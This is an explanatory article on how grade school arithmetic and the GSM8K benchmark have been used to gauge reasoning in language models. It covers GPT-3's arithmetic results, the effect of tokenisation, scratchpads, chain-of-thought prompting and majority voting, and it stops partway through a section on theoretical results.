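# Grade school arithmetic as an indicator of reasoning progress in language models

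## What does grade school arithmetic measure in a language model?

Grade school arithmetic consists of adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, and using those operations to answer questions about everyday things. Since 2020, researchers have given such exercises to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have treated the scores as a sign of how well the models reason. Some exercises are sums written in digits, such as 4,812 + 977, and others are word problems with a numerical answer. The best-known collection of word problems is GSM8K, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) of about 8,500 problems that the AI company OpenAI published in 2021.

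### Language models in brief

A language model takes a piece of text and produces a likely continuation. It handles text in units called tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model may receive as "un", "believe" and "able". Models also receive numbers as tokens, each of which may hold one digit or several.

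Ernest Davis's *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence* describes how a language model generates text. Given the tokens *w*₁ … *w*ₙ, the model computes the probability of each possible next token, P(*w*ₙ₊₁ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ). It picks a probable one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text until it reaches a stopping point. This procedure doesn't include a calculator, so the model produces "107" after "35 + 72 =" only if its own computation makes "107" the likely continuation.

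The model's parameters, a long list of numbers, determine those probabilities. According to Davis, the systems of 2023 had between a billion and a trillion parameters. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text and gradually adjust the parameters so that its predictions match the text more closely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers can then fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of a particular task, such as a few thousand solved word problems.

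In few-shot prompting, the user gives the model a few solved examples and an unsolved one, then lets it continue, without changing its parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 mainly in this way, typically with 10 to 100 examples. They preferred this method because a fine-tuned model can pick up accidental regularities in a narrow set of training examples, and its score may then exaggerate its real ability at the task. Among the tasks they chose to test "on-the-fly reasoning" were three-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and using a newly defined word in a sentence.

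### Bare arithmetic and word problems

Bare arithmetic problems, written in digits with no story around them, test exact calculation and very little else, because the operation is given and there is almost nothing to read. Researchers can also generate as many new problems as they need and make them harder by adding digits.

A word problem demands more. The solver has to read the story, work out which quantities matter, choose the operations and their order, and keep track of the intermediate results, and only then does the calculation count. Davis adds that the solver must know something about the world. In one of his examples George has seven pennies, a dime and three quarters, and Harriet has four pennies and four quarters. George gives Harriet 31 cents in exact change, and Harriet then gives back half of her pennies. The sums are trivial. But the solver has to know what the coins are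 worth, see that 31 cents must here mean a quarter and six pennies, and understand that George no longer has the coins he gave away. (George ends up with 66 cents.)

Since a word problem mixes these skills, a wrong answer does not show which one failed. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, pulled two of them apart. One of their problems concerns Weng, who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. They posed it in four ways:

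| What the model receives | What it must produce | Skill tested |
|---|---|---|
| The story with its numbers | 10 | Setting up and calculating |
| 12 × (50/60) | 10 | Calculating |
| The story with its numbers | 12 × (50/60) | Setting up |
| The story with *x* dollars and *y* minutes | *x* × (*y*/60) | Setting up |

Cheng and colleagues ran these versions on GSM8K problems with fairly small models, of 1 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without writing out any steps. The models were better at setting up the expression than at computing its value. A model that has understood the story can therefore still score low on word problems because it calculates poorly. The models also made many mistakes in setting up the expression. On the version with letters, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 45.7% right and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model got 76.8%. Another language model marked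 those expressions and agreed with human markers on 94% of a sample of 120, so the figures contain some error.

### How GSM8K was made

People wrote the problems in GSM8K. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) explain in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that OpenAI hired freelancers for the first thousand and then Surge AI, a data-labelling company, for the rest. Surge AI later published the writers' instructions, which were short. A solution had to take between two and eight steps and use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Every calculation had to be easy enough to do mentally, such as 7 × 8 or 36 + 110, and the answer had to be a single whole number. Writers could start from questions that GPT-3 had generated, but many of those made no sense, and most writers found it easier to start from scratch.

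Variety was very important to the designers. Many older collections repeated the same few problems with the names changed, so a model could do well by learning the template. Surge AI told its writers not to reuse a setting, measured how similar each problem was to every other, and discarded those that were too close. One discarded pair had the same structure, but one problem was about bottles of soda and water and the other was about pens and pencils.

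The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. Developers may fine-tune a model on the training problems. The published score is the share of test problems the model gets right.

Other workers solved every problem again, and the team fixed or dropped those where the answers disagreed. Some disagreements came from ambiguity. In one problem, Nathan adds half of the 14 blankets in a closet to the bed, but the writer had not made clear whether a blanket was already on the bed. In a second check on a smaller sample, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of problems, and Cobbe and colleagues estimate that under 2% of the whole set has errors serious enough to invalidate the question. At 1.7%, about 22 of the test problems would be faulty, so a perfect solver might score slightly below 100%.

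### A worked problem

In one sample problem from Cobbe and colleagues' paper, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week, and 16 people share them equally. How many cookies does each person eat?

The written solution has three steps. Four batches of two dozen make 4 × 2 = 8 dozen. A dozen is 12, so Beth has 8 × 12 = 96 cookies. When 16 people share them equally, each gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6.

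A model can go wrong at any point along the way, and each slip leads to its own wrong answer:

| Point in the solution | Possible slip | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the story | Counting one batch instead of four | 24 ÷ 16 = 1.5 |
| Knowing what a dozen is | Treating 8 dozen as 8 cookies | 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5 |
| Calculating | Taking 8 × 12 to be 86 | 86 ÷ 16 = 5.375 |
| Keeping track of the question | Stopping at the total | 96 |

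The original wording adds two small traps. A careless reader could take "4, 2 dozen batches" for 42 dozen, and "in a week" has no bearing on the answer but might lead a solver to divide by seven.

Real mistakes from 2021 show the same spread. Cobbe and colleagues printed a handful of solutions, picked for variety, including some by a fine-tuned GPT-3. In one problem, a kennel keeps three German Shepherds, which eat 5 kilograms of food each per day, and two bulldogs, which eat 3 kilograms each. The weekly total is 147 kilograms. The model multiplied 5 by 7 and 3 by 7, added the results and answered 56. Its arithmetic was correct, but it left out the number of dogs. In another problem, Jeff and Brad divide $100, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The model set up the correct equation, 5*x* = 100, but then wrote that *x* was 25, which gave Jeff the full $100 instead of $80. The usual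 scoring method, exact match, gives credit only when the final answer is right, so it counts both solutions as wrong without distinguishing the errors.

### Why researchers chose such easy problems

One attraction of GSM8K was that it was easy to mark. A program can check all 1,319 answers without a human judge, which is not true of an essay or an ordinary written proof. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes on its *GSM8K* page that exact-match scoring makes it easy to compare models and ways of prompting them. But a model sometimes reaches the right number by faulty reasoning and is still marked correct. Cobbe and colleagues ran into this problem when they used final answers to train verifiers, models that estimate whether a solution is correct.

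Easy concepts also made failures easier to interpret. Cobbe and colleagues wrote that a bright middle school student should be able to solve every problem in the set, so a lack of advanced mathematics could hardly explain a model's failures. The MATH dataset of high school competition problems already existed in 2021, but they considered it too hard for the models of the day to measure progress well. They wanted a test that was difficult for the best models but not hopeless.

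The models failed many of these problems. OpenAI reported in its announcement that its best system, which used a verifier, scored 55% on a sample of them, nearly double the accuracy of a fine-tuned GPT-3. Children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on the same sample, but the group was small, so their score is only a rough comparison. GPT-3's poor results were striking because it could already write fluent prose.

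OpenAI's explanation was that a single mistake ruins a solution, and that a model generating one token at a time could not go back to correct it. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and never recovers from a mistake. It will solve about 90% of two-step problems (0.95²) but only about 66% of eight-step problems (0.95⁸). GSM8K therefore partly tests reliability over several steps, which bare arithmetic problems with two- or three-digit numbers hardly test.

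### From a score to an indicator

How much a GSM8K score proves depends on the claim it is used to support. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined 445 benchmarks for construct validity, a term from psychological testing for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. They judged it a generally valid test of grade school maths questions, but thought the case less clear when scores are taken as evidence of logical reasoning in general. They also noted that Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator, which the benchmark itself does not include, so scores can differ because of the set-up alone. Adam Mahdi, a lead author of the review, compared the problem to judging a first grader's ability. In remarks reported by Gizmodo, he doubted that anyone could conclude that a child who correctly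 adds two and five has mastered mathematical reasoning.

Settling that doubt requires evidence about how the scores relate to other things, because the content of the problems is not enough. An indicator of reasoning progress should pass three tests.

**Scores track other reasoning abilities at a given time.** If arithmetic is a good indicator, ranking a particular year's models by arithmetic score should give much the same order as ranking them on logic puzzles or science questions. Psychologists call this convergent validity. A match is limited evidence, because larger models with more training tend to be better at most things, so arithmetic scores may show no more than model size would. The comparison also needs models whose scores differ. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) measures this by the standard deviation of scores among models of about the same date. As that figure approaches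 zero, the benchmark is saturated and its scores vary too little to correlate with others. GSM8K has reached this stage among leading models, and *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) classes it as a "saturated legacy benchmark". *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

Arithmetic is a leading indicator of reasoning only if gains in arithmetic come before gains elsewhere. If arithmetic and scientific reasoning improve in the same month, the arithmetic score may be a convenient substitute for a science exam, but it gives no advance warning. It is much less certain that arithmetic comes first for language models than for children, who learn sums before algebra and algebra before calculus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the models' abilities as "jagged", meaning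 that the same system can excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. Establishing whether arithmetic improves first requires dated results.

**The scores support numerical forecasts that come true.** A forecaster has to name a figure in advance, such as the score models will reach by a certain date or the model size needed to reach a certain score, and later results have to be close to it. Correct forecasts of GSM8K scores would show that progress on GSM8K is regular. To be evidence about reasoning more widely, a forecast has to use arithmetic scores to correctly predict something else, such as results on competition mathematics. Forecasting only the direction of change is not enough, because almost everyone who predicted in 2021 that models would improve was right, including people whose dates were wrong by years.

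## Why did early language models fail at sums, and what did people conclude?

A year before GPT-3, Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind tested how much school mathematics a neural network could learn from examples (*Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, 2019). They wrote a program that generated questions on arithmetic, algebra, probability and other topics, most of them from a national school curriculum up to age 16, and used it to produce two million training examples for each type of question. They then tested the networks on new questions of the same difficulty, and on harder ones with larger numbers or longer lists of numbers than any in the training set. An answer earned credit only if every character was right.

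The best network was a transformer, the design used by GPT-3 and most later language models. It had 30 million parameters, which is tiny by later standards. Averaged over question types, it correctly answered 76% of the ordinary questions and 50% of the harder ones, while older designs reached at most 58% and 43%.

Those averages combined very good results with poor ones. The transformer was nearly perfect at rounding, and it scored 90% or more on adding and subtracting several numbers and on multiplying and dividing them. But when a question mixed all four operations and used brackets, its score fell to about 50%. The answers to the mixed questions were no larger than the others, so size can't explain the drop. Saxton and colleagues suspected that the transformer had trouble with intermediate results. A network can add up a list by treating the numbers more or less in parallel, but to work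 out (3 + 5) × (9 − 2) it must find 8 and 7 before it can multiply them. Their network had to answer straight away, without writing down the 8 and the 7. They concluded that on many question types it had learned fairly shallow tricks instead of a method.

The transformer made some odd mistakes. Asked to add a row of ones, it was right for up to six of them, but gave 6 as the sum of seven ones. Yet it could correctly add the seven numbers −34, 53, −936, −297, 162, −242 and −128. Saxton and colleagues had no good explanation, but guessed that the network added the numbers in groups and relied on differences between the numbers to keep the groups apart. It once correctly answered "Calculate 17 * 4." with 68, but gave 69 when the full stop was removed. It coped with larger numbers than it had trained on, but failed completely when it had to add more of them. On 40 questions from exams for British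 16-year-olds, it got 14 right, about an E grade.

This network read its questions one character at a time, so each digit was a separate input. Many people later blamed GPT-3's mistakes on tokens that hid the digits, but that explanation does not apply to this network.

### What GPT-3 got right and wrong

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3's arithmetic with few-shot prompting, placing 50 solved problems before each new one, such as "What is 98 plus 45?" They tested eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 2,000 random problems of each of ten kinds. All eight had trained on the same amount of text. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for the three largest models, and for the largest without solved examples.

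| Problem | 6.7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 175 billion | 175 billion, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| 2-digit subtraction | 13.6 | 52.4 | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| 3-digit addition | 0.90 | 8.40 | 80.4 | 34.2 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 1.05 | 9.20 | 94.2 | 48.3 |
| 4-digit addition | 0.15 | 0.40 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| 4-digit subtraction | 0.05 | 0.40 | 26.8 | 7.5 |
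| 5-digit addition | 0.00 | 0.05 | 9.3 | 0.7 |
| 5-digit subtraction | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.9 | 0.8 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 6.10 | 7.05 | 29.2 | 19.8 |
| Two operations on one-digit numbers | 7.60 | 9.95 | 21.3 | 9.8 |

GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, but only about a quarter of the four-digit ones and fewer than a tenth of the five-digit ones. Someone who has learned column addition makes a few more mistakes on longer sums, but does not go from perfect to mostly wrong when the numbers grow from two digits to four.

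The bottom row contains problems like 6 + (4 × 8). The numbers are small, but GPT-3 still failed on almost four out of five problems. As with Saxton and colleagues' mixed questions, the solver must first find an intermediate result (here 32), but GPT-3 had to answer immediately.

Most people focused on the difference between the two largest models. The score on three-digit addition rose from 8.4% to 80.4%, after hardly changing across the six smaller models. The largest model had more than 13 times as many parameters as the next, and Brown and colleagues trained nothing in between, so we can't tell from their results how sudden the change was. Exact-match scoring may also exaggerate the change, since an answer with one wrong digit gets no credit.

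### Did GPT-3 calculate, or remember?

GPT-3 was trained on a large part of the public internet, which contains many sums, so Brown and colleagues checked whether it had memorised the answers. They searched the training text for each of their 2,000 three-digit additions, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. For subtraction they found two. The search would have missed sums in other layouts, such as columns or tables. Still, there are a million ways to pair two numbers below 1,000, and a model that had memorised only the sums that appeared in full in its training text would be unlikely to get 80% of a random sample right.

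Brown and colleagues also looked at GPT-3's wrong answers and found that it often failed to carry a one. Adding 556 and 497 without the carry from the ones column, for instance, gives 1,043 instead of 1,053. They took such errors as a sign that the model was attempting the calculation rather than looking up the answer. This is reasonable but fairly weak evidence, because they gave no figure for how often the errors occurred, and a model that only estimates the answer will also produce numbers with one wrong digit.

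A model that calculates should do about equally well on 23 × 18 and 24 × 18, however often each number appears in its training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They used models from the research group EleutherAI, the largest with about 6 billion parameters, because the training text was public, unlike that of OpenAI's GPT-3. They counted how often each number appeared in that text and found that the models were more accurate on problems with common numbers. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth.

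The correlation Razeghi and colleagues found between accuracy and how common the numbers were is hard to reconcile with a procedure that treats all digits alike. It doesn't prove that frequency causes the accuracy, though, and the models were much smaller than GPT-3. It also doesn't show that they had memorised whole sums, since it concerns only how common the numbers were. GPT-3 probably did "compute" in the limited sense that it produced answers to sums it had never read. But its scores on longer sums had already shown that it didn't have a method that worked for any two numbers.

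### Tokens that hide the digits

Gwern Branwen, a writer and early believer in large language models, thought that the arithmetic itself was easy and that GPT-3 struggled because of how numbers were presented to it. GPT-3's tokens come from byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text, so that common strings become single tokens. This works well for words, but a common number such as 2000 can be a single token while a less common one is split at points unrelated to place value.

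In the sum 4,812 + 977, the number 4812 can be split into the tokens 481 and 2, or into 48 and 12. The model receives each token as an arbitrary code, and nothing in the code for "481" shows that it stands for a 4, an 8 and a 1. The model has to learn this from text, for hundreds of such tokens. Even then, the tokens don't line up as column addition requires, because the 2 in 4,812 must be added to the last 7 in 977, and that 7 may be part of a longer token. A token's value also depends on the digits that follow it, so "481" means 4,810 in this number and 481 when it stands alone.

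With one token per digit, the model receives 4,812 + 977 as 4, 8, 1, 2 and 9, 7, 7, which is much closer to what a child sees on squared paper. The model still has to count the digits after the 9 to treat it as 900. It also writes its answer from left to right, so it must produce the 5 in 5,789 first, even though that digit depends on a carry from the hundreds column.

Brown and colleagues knew about the problem from their word-unscrambling tests, which required the model to break its tokens into smaller pieces. Even the largest model restored fewer than 1% of the words that were spelled backwards.

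Branwen predicted that if models received numbers split into single digits, their scores would rise much more smoothly with size and far smaller models would match GPT-3.

Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) came close to a test of the second prediction in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*. They fine-tuned versions of T5, an earlier and much smaller Google model, on additions and subtractions, and wrote the same numbers in different ways:

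| How the number 32 is written | Result |
|---|---|
| 32, split by the ordinary tokeniser | Failed to learn five-digit addition |
| 3 2, with a space between the digits | Learned with difficulty |
| 3 10e1 2, with a marker for the place of each digit | Learned to add and subtract numbers of up to 60 digits |

The format made a large difference, as Branwen expected. The model did best when the input labelled each digit as tens, hundreds and so on, so that it no longer had to count places. Separating the digits was not enough. Nogueira and colleagues also found that no format, model size or number of training examples led the model to learn a rule for addition that worked on numbers longer than those in its training.

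Later experiments on OpenAI's models support the same conclusion. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers into groups of up to three digits, starting from the left, so that 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization Counts*, used commas to force groups that start from the right, as in 1,234,567. The groups then line up when the numbers are added, and the models got many more sums right. Only the punctuation changed, so the way the numbers were split must have caused some of the earlier mistakes. The effect was smaller in the stronger models, which seem to have learned to work around the awkward splits.

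The small transformer of 2019 also supports Branwen's explanation. It read individual characters and scored at least 90% on adding and subtracting several numbers, with about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's parameters. The comparison isn't quite fair, because it had trained on millions of arithmetic questions, while GPT-3 had learned arithmetic from ordinary text. The small transformer also gave 6 as the sum of seven ones and struggled with brackets, even though it read each digit separately. Tokenization made sums harder, but it doesn't explain all the failures.

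These experiments leave the prediction about smoother curves mostly untested. A proper test would involve training the same series of models twice on the same text, once with digit tokens and once without, and comparing how scores rise with model size. Nogueira and colleagues fine-tuned existing models instead. Some developers have changed their tokenisers anyway. Google's PaLM and Meta's first LLaMA models receive numbers one digit at a time.

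### What fifty examples could teach

In late May 2020, Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who had spent a lot of time with GPT-2, wrote *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, which treats GPT-3 as a bigger version of its predecessor. In the discussion below the post, Nostalgebraist listed arithmetic among the very basic abilities that appear only at a very large scale, and unreliably even then. Nostalgebraist was most surprised by how large a model had to be before it could do simple sums from examples.

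Nostalgebraist also asked what the 50 solved problems were for. If GPT-3 already knew addition from its training text, it shouldn't need them, since a plus sign means the same thing everywhere. If it was working out the meaning of the plus sign from the examples, that would be remarkable, because it would mean a language model could pick up any formal system on the spot. Nostalgebraist doubted that it could, and suggested testing it by giving the model made-up operations and comparing its scores with those on real arithmetic. One reader proposed an operation written "@", with examples such as 3@7 = 8 and 4@4 = 3.

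Brown and colleagues had no such test, but they did report scores with zero, one and 50 examples, which offer some evidence on the question. On two-digit addition, GPT-3 went from 76.9% with no examples to 99.6% with one, and the other 49 added almost nothing. One example was apparently enough to show it what kind of answer to give. On harder sums, the later examples did help. Accuracy on four-digit addition rose from 4.0% to 14.0% with the first example and to 25.5% with all 50. That is a larger improvement than one would expect if the examples only identified the task, but it falls far short of showing that GPT-3 could learn an unfamiliar operation.

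Other readers drew much bolder conclusions from the same table. One had tried and failed to get GPT-2 to do basic arithmetic, and so had put the chance that existing methods would lead to superintelligence below 30%. After GPT-3, this reader raised the estimate above 60%. They expected that a model 10 to 100 times larger, given a few examples, would use calculus and trigonometry almost as a person does, because language, mathematics and abstract reasoning seemed to them to lie on a single scale.

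That argument depends on the assumption that whatever enabled GPT-3 to progress from two-digit to three-digit sums would also enable it to progress from sums to calculus. Nothing in the table supports this. The prediction is also hard to check, because later models differed from GPT-3 in their training as well as their size.

Nostalgebraist later wrote that the post held up well. It does describe the GPT-3 models accurately, since arithmetic came late in them and was unreliable. But the small transformer of 2019 shows that a network doesn't have to be huge to add. When the ability appears depends a great deal on what the model trains on and how it receives the numbers, so its late appearance in GPT-3 is weak evidence of how far the model was from other kinds of reasoning.

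### A jump in sums and a steady average

Lukas Finnveden asked whether the jump in arithmetic made jumps elsewhere more likely. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), he took the scores of all eight GPT-3 models and grouped the tests into categories such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. He put the scores on a common scale, from random guessing to his estimate of the best possible score. Then he plotted each category's scores against how well the models predicted text, which improves steadily as developers use more computing power.

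Scores in most categories rose at a similar, fairly even pace, but scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words barely improved at first and then rose steeply. OpenAI's own chart of average scores bent upwards at the end, partly because it gave every test the same weight and ten of the tests were arithmetic, compared with an average of about four and a half tests per category. When Finnveden gave each category the same weight, most of the bend went away.

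He attributed this to sums being a narrow task, which becomes easy once a model has found the trick. A system that has to do well at many different things is less likely to improve all at once, because it would have to find many tricks at the same time. So he now thought it less likely than before that larger models alone would bring a big surprise across many tasks, and he expected steady progress instead. He thought near-perfect scores on the GPT-3 tests would take at least 1,000 times more computing power, and more likely 100,000 to a million times more.

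"Trick" only partly describes how GPT-3 did sums, because a trick for addition should work on numbers of any length, and GPT-3's method did not.

Two years later Google published PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, and Finnveden added it to his graph in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022). PaLM's results on common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension were on the line he had drawn from the GPT-3 models alone. Its result on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, was above the line and its result on question answering was below it, but the average was right on the line.

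Finnveden himself was cautious about this result. The average depended on how he weighted the tests, and he called that weighting arbitrary. Training methods had improved since 2020, so a model that only matched the line had arguably underperformed. New research had also shown that the formulas he used to estimate how well a model would predict text from its computing power did not describe the most efficient way to train a model.

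He repeated the exercise in 2023 with PaLM 2 and GPT-4, using newer formulas. PaLM 2 was again close to the trend. OpenAI had published GPT-4's results on only four of the tests he was tracking. GPT-4 did better than expected on grade school science questions, worse on a pronoun test and on a reading test that involves some arithmetic, and about as expected on everyday common sense. Its average was again on the trend line, but four tests, most of them nearly solved, are weak evidence.

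These checks support Finnveden's main point, that arithmetic scores can leap while a broad average improves steadily, but they don't show that sudden jumps are rare. *PaLM*, Google's paper on the model, describes steep improvements at the largest size on many tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests that researchers contributed. An average can rise smoothly while individual tests in it jump at different times, so someone who cares about one ability may still be surprised. Finnveden's comments on PaLM also left out arithmetic, so they cannot settle whether his explanation for the sums was right.

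## Why does writing out the steps help so much?

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on the GSM8K training problems. The model got 20.6% of the test problems right when it was trained on solutions that included the written steps, but only 5.2% when it was trained to give just the final answer.

The models in this comparison had a calculator that computed the result whenever they wrote a calculation in a special format. A model that writes no calculations can't use it, so losing the calculator probably explains part of the fall. But later experiments without a calculator found even larger gaps.

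### Scratchpads

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained models to write their working in a "scratchpad" before the answer. For 29 + 57, the working looked roughly like this:

| Digits still to add | Answer so far | Carry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 9 + 5 7 | | 0 |
| 2 + 5 | 6 | 1 |
| none | 8 6 | 0 |

The scratchpad lets the model add the units first and write down the carry, as a child does, instead of starting with the 8.

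Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums with up to eight digits. Models with scratchpads learned to add once they were above a certain size, while models without them failed at every size. On sums with nine or ten digits, the models without scratchpads failed completely, but larger models with scratchpads did better than smaller ones. Even one or two extra digits was progress, because Nogueira and colleagues' number formats had not enabled models to add sums longer than those in training.

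The method also helped with other calculations. After seeing four solved examples, a model with 137 billion parameters evaluated 8.8% of a set of polynomials correctly when it answered directly and 20.1% when it first wrote down the value of each term. But a model has to learn how to write useful steps. When Nye and colleagues trained a model on only 374 human-written Python programs and asked it to predict the output of such programs, it did worse with a scratchpad (5%) than without (10%).

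### Chain-of-thought prompting

A few weeks later, researchers at Google got large models to write out similar steps with no extra training. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used ordinary few-shot prompting but added the steps to the solved examples. The researchers wrote eight examples by hand and placed the same eight before every GSM8K problem.

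"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" includes a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt contained a different solved problem that showed only the answer, the model said 27 apples were left. When the prompt also showed the steps for that solved problem, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

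According to the comparison in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), the 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 17.9% on GSM8K with ordinary examples and 56.9% with worked ones. The higher score slightly beat OpenAI's 55% with a verifier, which had needed thousands of training solutions.

Wei and colleagues then tried to find out which part of the method mattered, by changing the examples in three ways:

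- **Dots instead of steps.** The model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed. This gave it extra tokens to compute with but no intermediate results, and it did about as well as with no steps.
- **Steps after the answer.** If the steps helped only by bringing relevant knowledge to the fore, they should still have helped here. They didn't.
- **An equation alone.** This helped with problems of one or two steps but not much with GSM8K, whose stories are hard to turn into an equation in one go.

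These results suggest that the content of the steps matters, and that the model has to write them before the answer. The researchers also checked 50 solutions in which LaMDA, another Google model, had reached the right answer, and found the reasoning correct in all but two. Of 50 wrong solutions, 46% were nearly right, with a minor error such as a miscalculation or a missing step, and the rest had serious errors of understanding or coherence.

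In Wei and colleagues' tests, writing out the steps helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, because smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps. It also did little or nothing for problems that took a single calculation.

### "Let's think step by step"

Kojima and colleagues showed that the worked examples weren't essential either. They gave the model a problem with no solved examples (zero-shot prompting) and added "Let's think step by step" after it. The model then wrote out some reasoning. They fed the problem and the reasoning back to the model, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number it produced as its answer.

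*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* tested the effect of adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. With it, the GSM8K score of text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Giving the model eight solved examples instead raised the score to only 15.6% if the examples left out the steps, and to 48.7% if they included them. The single sentence therefore produced about four-fifths of the improvement that eight examples with steps did.

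The sentence contains no mathematics, so the model must already have been able to produce the steps but didn't when the prompt called for an immediate answer. This bears on Nostalgebraist's question about what GPT-3 learned from its 50 solved sums. As in Wei and colleagues' tests, the gain depended on the task. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems, but rose only slightly or fell on two sets of easier problems that didn't need several steps.

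### Majority vote

A model can write out the steps and still make a mistake in one of them. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) reduced the effect of such mistakes by having the model solve each problem many times.

Researchers normally had the model choose the most probable token each time, which gives one solution. Wang and colleagues had it choose among the probable tokens with some randomness, so each attempt gave a different solution. They collected 40 solutions and took the most common final answer, ignoring the steps.

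Here is how a vote might go on one of the sample problems in the GSM8K paper. Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Half of the people drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 each, and one drinks 5. How many are left? The five attempts below are invented:

| Attempt | Sodas drunk | Sodas left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 | 14 |
| 2 | 5 + 9 + 8 + 3 = 25 | 11 |
| 3 | 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 | 14 |
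| 4 | 3 + 8 + 5 = 16 | 20 |
| 5 | Subtracts 9, 8 and 5 in turn from 36 | 14 |

The vote gives 14, which is correct. The second attempt counts an extra 3, and the fourth forgets that three people drank 3 sodas each. Correct solutions agree with each other even when they take different routes, whereas mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. (The second attempt copies the official solution in the GSM8K paper, which really does add the stray 3 and give the answer as 11. A model that answered 14 would be marked wrong.)

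With 40 attempts, PaLM's GSM8K score rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, and the score of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 rose from 60.1% to 78.0%. Weaker models gained less. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, went from 4.1% to 7.3%.

A vote can produce the right answer even when most attempts are wrong. If 40% of a model's attempts at a problem are correct and no wrong answer gets more than 10%, a vote over 40 attempts will almost always pick the right one. But if the model's most common answer is wrong, more attempts only make the vote more likely to pick it. PaLM's 74.4% therefore means that its most frequent answer was correct on about three quarters of the problems.

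Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to solutions that PaLM gave a higher probability. This didn't help, because PaLM gave right and wrong solutions nearly the same probability. But agreement between its attempts was a fairly good guide to which solution to trust.

### A fixed number of layers

The usual explanation for why written steps help starts with how a transformer computes. It passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer uses what the layer below computed for that token and the ones before it, and the top layer produces the probabilities for the next token.

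A model with 30 layers has at most 30 stages in which to work out its next token, whether the problem is easy or hard. A longer problem gives it more tokens to process in parallel, but no more stages. Those stages are enough for tasks that split into independent parts, such as looking for a word in a text, but the limit is a handicap when each result depends on the one before.

In the cafeteria problem, the model must find the 3 before it can add 6. If it answers immediately, earlier layers have to compute the 3 and later layers have to do the addition. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones within a pass, so the model can't use an addition mechanism in a layer that comes before the 3 is computed.

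When the model writes "3", that token goes back into the first layer, and the model can use every layer again for the next calculation. A model with *L* layers that writes *T* tokens before its answer can carry out roughly *T* × *L* stages in sequence. Nye and colleagues also pointed out that a written 3 is exactly 3, whereas a number represented only by activity inside the network may be slightly off, and such errors can build up.

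This would also explain why the dots failed. They give the model more tokens but don't carry any result from one pass to the next. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Ceiling of a Task* that filler tokens have reproduced some of the gains in later experiments. Extra room for parallel computation can therefore help, but it can't replace a long series of dependent steps.

### What the theory proves about arithmetic

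Feng, Zhang and colleagues turned this argument into theorems in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023). One of their tasks is to evaluate expressions with brackets and the four basic operations. To avoid decimals and very large numbers, they did arithmetic modulo a prime number *p*, which uses only the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1. With *p* = 7, 5 + 4 = 2.

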